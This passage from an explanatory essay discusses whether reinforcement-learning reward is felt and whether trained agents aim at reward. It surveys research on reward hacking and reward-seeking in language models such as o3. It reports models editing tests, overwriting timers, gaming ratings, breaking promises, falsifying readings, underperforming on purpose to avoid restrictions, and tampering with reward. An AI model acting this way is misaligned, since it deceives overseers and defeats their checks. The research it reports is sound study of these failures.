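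Tomasik thinks these agents deserve only a tiny amount of concern. He guesses that a fruit fly, with its 100,000 neurons, might matter thousands of times more than one update of a learning algorithm, though he admits that he made the number up. Since a computer performs thousands of updates in the time a fly needs for one, a laptop running the algorithm might matter about as much as one insect. He suggests adopting the rules for animal experiments, which would mean using fewer such agents and replacing punishments with rewards where possible. However, his own argument gives reason to doubt that replacing punishments with rewards would help.

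One objection is that our brains contain many subsystems at least as complex as these programs, and we don't notice them feeling anything. Tomasik replies that the subsystems may be conscious but have too little influence on what we say and remember for us to know. He compares them to patients given the sedative midazolam, who may moan with pain during a procedure and remember nothing afterwards. But those patients show their pain in their behaviour at the time, and brain subsystems give no comparable sign.

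The step from the second premise to the third is a more serious difficulty. The closest match between brains and algorithms is the dopamine error signal, and Berridge's experiments separate dopamine from pleasure. Tomasik knows this work and suggests that the reward itself may trigger liking once it becomes conscious, but that is a guess. The premise about degrees also applies to a wide range of software. Tomasik accepts that a basic software object, which takes inputs, stores values and passes them on, could count as marginally conscious on some theories. If so, reinforcement learning is only one of many reasons for concern about software, and perhaps not an important one.

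### What a felt evaluation would have to do

In his May 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin gives a more selective account of what a state must do, besides being conscious, to feel good or bad. He says it must pick out something that is happening or that the agent imagines, such as an action or an object, and motivate a response that amounts to judging that thing good or bad, perhaps by causing the agent to learn. When someone presses a bruise, the pain is about the pressing and makes them stop. Someone who turns left at a junction out of habit also responds to what they see, but doesn't judge the junction good or bad. Butlin adds, more tentatively, that the state should feed into further thought instead of causing the action directly.

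He then applies these conditions to a simple network in training. The network turns an input into an action in one forward pass, a single run of calculations from input to output. The reward arrives afterward, so it can't be part of an evaluation that the network felt while processing the input. Butlin states that this argument assumes any such experience would have to occur during the forward pass. Someone who thinks the subject of the experience is the whole learner, including the algorithm that changes the weights, could reject that assumption. If Butlin is right, the temporal-difference error can't be part of such an evaluation either, since the algorithm computes it after the action.

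The argument doesn't apply to agents that take past rewards as input. Butlin's example is algorithm distillation, in which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes a record of earlier observations, actions and rewards. The network can connect a reward with the observations and actions that preceded it and act differently as a result, so a reward could cause an evaluation inside the network.

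Some evaluations need no reward. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, has a value network that evaluates positions the program might reach, which makes the moves leading to them more or less likely. This resembles a person imagining an outcome and finding it attractive or unpleasant, and it happens after training has ended. The action values in a DQN agent are weaker candidates for pleasure or pain. They are the final product of the evaluation and lead directly to a choice, so Butlin compares them to feeling motivated, which he doesn't count as a valenced experience.

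None of this shows that AlphaGo feels anything, because being conscious is a separate condition, but it moves the question away from the reward signal. On Berg's theory, a network that has stopped learning feels nothing, whereas Butlin sees no reason to think continued training is necessary. Butlin also considers the view that only living things, which have to keep themselves alive, can have experiences that are good or bad for them. He replies that animals have such experiences about things other than their own survival, such as reproduction, and that a machine could copy the internal processes involved. He is assuming that experience depends on those processes and not on being alive, which is much of what his opponents deny.

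### What the definition leaves open

At the same meeting, UMass Amherst's *First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, the computer scientist Philip Thomas gave a talk on "qualia optimization". Qualia are the felt qualities of experience. Thomas assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems may one day have them, and proposes that developers should then consider the quality of those experiences as well as the system's performance. If two training methods produced equally capable robots but one involved far more distress, a developer who looked only at the return would have no reason to prefer the less distressing one.

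This proposal treats how good or bad an agent feels as separate from its reward. Developers would have to measure the feeling separately, and nobody yet has an accepted way to do so. If the reward were the feeling, maximising one would maximise the other, and adding 10 to every reward would improve the agent's welfare.

A reward is a number defined only by its role in an algorithm, so the definition doesn't imply a sensation. It doesn't determine whether the system that receives the number is conscious, or which of its internal states would carry a feeling. It also doesn't rule out that some reinforcement learners have experiences, or that a system that never receives a reward has them.

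## Is reward the trained agent's goal?

Saying that an agent "wants reward" can mean three things: the designer used the reward function to state a goal, training favours policies that score highly, or the trained policy itself chooses actions in order to get reward. The first two can be true when the third is false, so the third has to be checked for each agent. Experiments from 2026 suggest that training can push a language model partway towards choosing actions to get reward, at least before safety training.

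### Three claims about one number

The designer of the corridor robot wants it to reach the exit and writes a reward of 1 for getting there. Training then makes "right" more and more likely. The trained network's only input is the robot's position, so it can't represent reward, let alone prefer it. If the designer then adds a reward of 1 for every bump into the wall in square 1, the trained robot still walks to the exit. With a gamma of 0.9, bumping forever has a discounted return of 10, while walking to the exit has a return of 0.729. Further training would change the robot's behaviour only if it happened to try the wall.

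A reward function can also differ from what its designer wants. Designers clip rewards, shift them and add hints to help an algorithm learn, often without changing what they want the agent to do. Sometimes the reward function is simply a poor statement of the goal. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game in which checkpoints earned points. It never finished the race, because it scored more by circling the checkpoints forever. Training selected for a high score, but this didn't produce the racing agent the designer wanted.

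### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents generally won't come to value reward above everything else. Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the policy directly and don't build a model of the environment.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and, when it can have only reward or the finished task, reliably chooses reward. This definition is about the agent's behaviour, so an agent can meet it without having any internal idea of reward.

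Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts litter in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising litter and reaching for it. The update doesn't make the robot think about the button. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to press the button instead of picking up litter. Turner thinks most goals an agent might pick up early in training would give it a similar reason.

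People seem to behave this way about drugs. Someone may avoid cocaine because they know it would be intensely rewarding. The theorems that guarantee Q-learning will find the best policy rule out such avoidance, because they assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Real agents explore far less. If the litter robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing its own button on each attempt, there is a 99% chance that it will never press the button in 10,000 attempts. In that case, REINFORCE never receives a reward for pressing that it could use to make pressing more likely.

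This part of the argument depends on the assumption about exploration. Turner accepts that a robot that hit the button by accident would become more likely to hit it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effect of hitting it. By contrast, a language model that learns to program by passing tests may get a chance to tamper with the tests on every task.

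Turner also argues that reward shouldn't be read as a measure of how good an outcome is. On this view, a reward function is more like a training schedule, and we should ask which habits it will build. This fits potential-based bonuses well, because designers add them without valuing them for their own sake. It fits the crash penalties in driving simulators less well. Knox and colleagues' criticism of those penalties depends on reading them as how much a crash counts against other outcomes, and an algorithm that maximises expected return does treat them that way.

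### Selection without a payment

Sam Ringer, another writer on AI safety, makes a related point about selection. One way to get a dog that sits on command is to give it a biscuit when it sits. Another is to ask 100 dogs to sit, breed from the ones that do, and repeat, without ever giving a dog a biscuit. Ringer thinks training a network is closer to breeding, because the network acts, a program alters its weights, and the altered network acts again.

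The comparison with dog breeding isn't exact. A breeder can select dogs that sit without knowing why they do it, while a gradient method calculates which way to change each weight. The method also moves in small steps from the current policy, so it may never reach a policy with a very high reward if all the policies around that one score badly.

A trained system doesn't necessarily want what its training rewarded. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but most people don't try to have as many children as they can. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot is rewarded for reaching the exit of a corridor, and the exit is the only red object there, training equally favours robots that pursue the exit, red things or reward.

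A network can still aim at reward even though it never receives any. In 2022 Turner argued that agents would learn what reward is too late for it to become their main aim. By 2025 Turner had dropped that argument for language models, because they learn about reward from text before their reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward like any others.

### Agents that do aim at reward

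A planner is built to aim at reward. It uses a model of the environment to predict how much reward each course of action would bring, and picks the best. Given a map of the corridor and the reward function, a planner walks to the exit without any training, and if the designer moves the reward to square 1, it turns round at once. AlphaGo searches through possible moves in much this way, favouring those with a high estimated chance of winning plus a bonus for moves it has explored less. A simpler example is a program that has a language model write 16 answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest. The program selects for a high score even though the language model itself may not aim for one.

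An agent may aim at the events that earn reward rather than at the reward number itself. AlphaGo, for example, looks for winning positions on the board. Its model of the world doesn't include the computer that records the result, so it can't plan to change the record. A planner whose model did include that computer might find that changing the record was its best plan.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues, against Turner, that a policy-gradient method can produce a reward-seeker without anyone designing one. In Branwen's example, a machine has one good lever and one bad lever, and they occasionally swap places. If the good lever starts on the left, a network with no memory learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after a swap, until more training changes its weights. A network with memory that takes past rewards as input can learn to detect the swap.

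Suppose an agent has been pulling a lever that pays out 80% of the time, while a second lever pays out 20% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that the two have just swapped. A failure is four times as likely after a swap as before one, so each failure in a row multiplies the odds of a swap by four. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 4 to 99, 16 to 99, 64 to 99 and then 256 to 99. The agent should therefore change levers after the fourth failure, when a swap is more likely than not. After training with REINFORCE, a recurrent network can behave like this even with its weights frozen. Although REINFORCE does no planning, the procedure it produces can follow the reward from one lever to the other.

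This is a good objection to basing the distinction on whether the agent was trained with a policy-gradient method. Whether the task can be done well without tracking reward seems to matter more. The lever task can't be, so training had to select for a network that tracks reward. The ordinary corridor doesn't require this, and the robot there never learns anything about reward.

### Do reward-seekers win the selection?

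A policy that sought reward would presumably score well on almost any task, which might give it an advantage in training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests testing such claims by asking how far an agent with a given motive would cause itself to be selected. A competent agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the distant future would get itself selected, because behaving well in training would give it more influence later. An agent that wanted a high number in the log files might not, because if it edited the logs without changing the reward used in the update, training would do nothing to preserve it.

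Agents with quite different motives can earn the same score. An agent might want to get reward, do the task, or wait for a chance to do something else, or it might have a jumble of habits that happen to work. One argument for expecting agents to seek reward is that training on any task would strengthen that aim, while training on mazes or sonnets strengthens habits specific to each. But knowing that it should score well does little to help an agent solve a maze. The network needs the skill whatever its motive, so the general aim may add very little. Neither argument looks strong enough to predict what training will produce.

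### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known early experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still jumped over obstacles well, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

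The reward function correctly described what the designers wanted, and training selected a policy that scored highly, but the agent still did not learn to go for the coin. One can describe the failure without mentioning goals, because "move right" and "get the coin" earned identical rewards in every training level and "move right" is the simpler rule.

The CoinRun experiment is weaker evidence about whether agents seek reward. An agent that wanted reward, and believed that it came from reaching the right-hand wall, would have run past the coin too. To distinguish that agent from one that wanted to reach the wall for its own sake, an experimenter would have to change the agent's beliefs about where reward comes from. Nobody could do that with the CoinRun agent, but it is possible with a language model.

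### Cheating on a test and wanting the score

Language models trained by reinforcement learning often cheat. A model asked to write a program may instead edit the tests or write the expected outputs into the code. This is usually called reward hacking, which Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, defines as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly. Rogero finds that models increasingly cheat on tests, and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

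Turner argued in 2025 that reward hacking does not prove that reward is a model's goal, because the term covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, the model finds an unintended way to get a high score, such as copying the expected outputs into its code. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function to return the largest value the computer can store. Turner thought that nearly all the observed cases were specification gaming, and cited an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, then gave it the chance to alter its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

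The distinction between specification gaming and reward tampering is useful but hard to apply in borderline cases. One model, told to make a program run faster, overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. This was specification gaming if the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, but tampering if the timer is part of the reward function.

Many intermediate cases are also possible. A model might aim to pass whatever counts as the task, including edited tests, without aiming to affect the number that reaches the training algorithm. Turner's 2025 criterion would not class this model as a reward optimiser, because it requires a model both to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time and to try to influence the reward signal itself. A model that always did what it expected its grader to favour, but never tampered with the grader, would fail the second requirement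 even though its behaviour would depend on reward throughout.

Reinforcement learning seems to make gaming more common. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight situations in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, a customer-service assistant should send every customer a link for rating the conversation, but it can game its ratings by leaving out the link when the customer is angry. In another, one file in a set of tasks is empty, and the model can invent an answer that passes a loose automatic check.

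In each of four pairs of models, the second model came from the first by further training that included reinforcement learning. The second model gamed its instructions more often in every pair, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% on the coding tasks and 43% on the others, perhaps because the models had practised so much on code. Some of the earlier models also struggled with the harder tasks, and a model can't cheat if it doesn't get far enough to have the chance. Telling models not to exploit a particular weakness, or letting them give up, reduced the gaming but didn't end it.

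Most of these tasks can't distinguish a model whose goal is a high score from one that has learned bad habits. One task comes closer by offering a choice between an action described as misaligned but highly rewarded and an aligned one with a low reward. Even there, the model may be trying to work out which answer the experimenter expects.

### What models write about their graders

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can search that reasoning for references to reward. In March 2026 OpenAI published an analysis by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of the model o3 at several stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They counted instances of "metagaming", meaning reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario.

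Metagaming became more common during training, in both alignment tests and hard engineering problems. In one alignment test, the share of attempts that included it rose steadily, even though the model's reasoning didn't get longer. The model also searched more often for a program that might be grading it. But more talk about reward didn't translate simply into worse behavior. The observed rate of successful reward hacking in training stayed very low, and on some tests the model misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

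Safety training had opposite effects on two tests. In a test where the model can falsify readings to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where it can deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model in the first test had stopped thinking about its graders or had only stopped writing about them.

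*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a simpler test on the same training run. The user asks for either an odd or an even number, and a stray line of data hints that the other kind will earn more reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model did. It ignored the hint when the line was labelled "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever stood out. It sometimes followed the hint even after being told that this would be misaligned and that a person would read its reasoning, and in one case it concluded that the warning was probably a bluff.

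Of these tests, this one comes closest to Turner's choice between reward and the task, because a model that returns an even number when the user wanted an odd one has clearly not done the task. But hints in prompts are unusual, so a capable model may suspect a trap, and its answer then depends on what it predicts the testers want to see.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoids this problem by training beliefs about what the grader rewards into the model instead of stating them in the prompt. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes with those beliefs.

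They began with minor choices of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or a comprehension, which is more compact. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 fake documents, including news articles, memos and textbook pages. One set described a grader that gives higher marks to comprehensions. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information, because a model might simply copy the behavior it read about.

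If a model is taught only that the grader prefers comprehensions and then starts writing them, it may be after higher marks, or it may have inferred that users probably like them too. So the team always paired the grader with another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, who wanted the opposite. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy to believe the reverse. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points.

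Most of the comparisons use gaps in log-odds, which give more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, where there is little room to move. A rise from 1% to 9% is 2.3 on this scale, while a rise from 50% to 58% is 0.3.

The team applied the method to o3 at four stages of its reinforcement learning, again without safety training, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The gap in favour of the grader grew during training against all three rivals, the third of which was a made-up European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the rivals against each other, so it is unlikely that the later versions had just become better at absorbing documents. The growth was clear on short programming tasks, but smaller and less certain on two of the four main tests.

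They then tried a choice that matters more. In this test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain editing tool, and the model can't finish its task without it. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
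| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference from the grader. The late version therefore usually broke its promise when it believed its developers demanded honesty, and usually kept it when it believed they wanted the task done no matter what. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

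The method also picked out models that others had trained to cheat. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to train a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that edits the tests it is supposed to pass. On the choice between loops and comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the same kind of training raised the gap only from 2 points to 15. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), stresses that cheating and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering how it is graded, and a reward-seeker may behave perfectly because it thinks good behaviour earns the most reward.

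This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model's behavior depend on what it believes earns reward, and it counts against the simplest version of Turner's view. But it comes from one training run, the tasks are mostly short, and the released o3 had further training. The method also wrongly found a slight preference for the grader on three tests out of four when Højmark and colleagues tried it on a model they had trained to please users.

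The results also don't meet Turner's full definition. The late version broke its promise to finish the task, so it wasn't giving up the task for reward, and it didn't try to change its own score. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to get something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

That last difference affects what the model would do once nobody was grading it, and researchers disagree about how to detect it. In the discussion published with *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one side argues that a model with a long-term plan wouldn't reveal itself by acting on such a crude hint, so the late o3 probably cared about reward on the task in front of it. The other side replies that such a model might reasonably expect no serious consequences, since developers rarely retrain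 a model from scratch over minor bad behaviour. The model may also seek reward so habitually that it no longer considers why.

Much of the model behaviour that annoys people in everyday use looks more like habit than pursuit of reward. Some users find that a model keeps praising its own honesty, or overstating how well a job went, after they have said they dislike it, whereas a model that was trying to please them would stop. Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 suggest something between habit and pursuit of reward. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its training reward fell and its behaviour changed, but mostly in style and presentation. A model may also seek reward only in tasks that look like exams, which is why Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

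### What is reward in an animal?

Philosophers have a version of the same problem about people and other animals. If reinforcement learning is a good model of the mind, something in us should play the part of reward, but it isn't obvious what. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) calls this the puzzle of reward in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk given at an Amherst symposium. In textbook reinforcement learning, reward is both the signal used to update estimates of value and the thing the agent tries to maximise. In an animal, the learning signal should be simple and inborn, but the thing maximised should be something the animal could plausibly be after ultimately.

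One answer, nativism, identifies reward with the inborn signals that food, sex and injury trigger. Everything else, from money to a sound that predicts cheese, gets its value from them. This suits the first job very well and the second badly. It implies that people pursue science and love only as a means to more of these signals, which is an old objection to the theory that people seek only pleasure. It also implies that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces the signal. People tend to see such behaviour as a problem, even when they find it hard to resist. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of compulsive phone scrolling.

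On the goal-based view, reward is instead the achievement of whatever a person wants for its own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children do well. That is a much more believable target. But people aren't born wanting to prove theorems, and if they learn to want it, that learning needs its own target. If the target is another goal, the same question arises about that goal. It's also hard to see how things as different as proving a theorem and tasting sugar could both be the same simple teaching signal.

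De Font-Reaulx's solution is that the mind learns from inborn signals but tries to maximise something else, a hidden quantity he calls basic value. The signals are evidence about that quantity. He compares this with sight. Light on the retina helps a person judge how far away a tree is, but the judgement is about the tree, not the retina. Similarly, the pleasant signal from a doughnut is evidence that doughnuts are worth having. Reading that it contains 600 calories is also evidence, and can make someone want it less without taking another bite.

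The mathematics barely changes, because the agent can still feed each signal into the usual temporal-difference update. In simple cases, its estimates settle on the right values if the signals are correct on average. Suppose a snack has a basic value of 2. If its signals are 1 and 3 equally often, the estimate settles around 2. If sugar adds 3 to every signal, the estimate settles around 5, and eating more of the snack won't correct the error. The person eating it has to learn from some other source that sugar inflates the signal.

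On this view, pressing a button to produce the signal is like painting a distant tree on one's glasses. De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational artificial agent of this kind wouldn't tamper with its reward either, since it would only be giving itself false evidence. That may well be right, but a designer would have to build such an agent, because REINFORCE doesn't give a network a hidden quantity to estimate.

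De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that governs motivation in proportion to its size. He denies that anything in the world has to correspond to it. For example, he imagines a man called Kurt who tries to maximise holiness. We could explain everything Kurt does even if holiness did not exist.

This keeps the theory free of controversial claims about ethics, but it seems to weaken the answer to the button. A signal can mislead only if there is a fact it can misrepresent. If no estimate of basic value is more accurate than another, it's unclear why the person at the button is mistaken. De Font-Reaulx could reply that the mistake is internal, because the person's own mind treats the signal as a sign of something else and would discount it on learning where it came from. But people with addictions often know where the urge comes from and act on it anyway.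 A comparison with sight partly answers this objection, since two equal lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them, but most people then believe the measurement rather than act on how the lines look.
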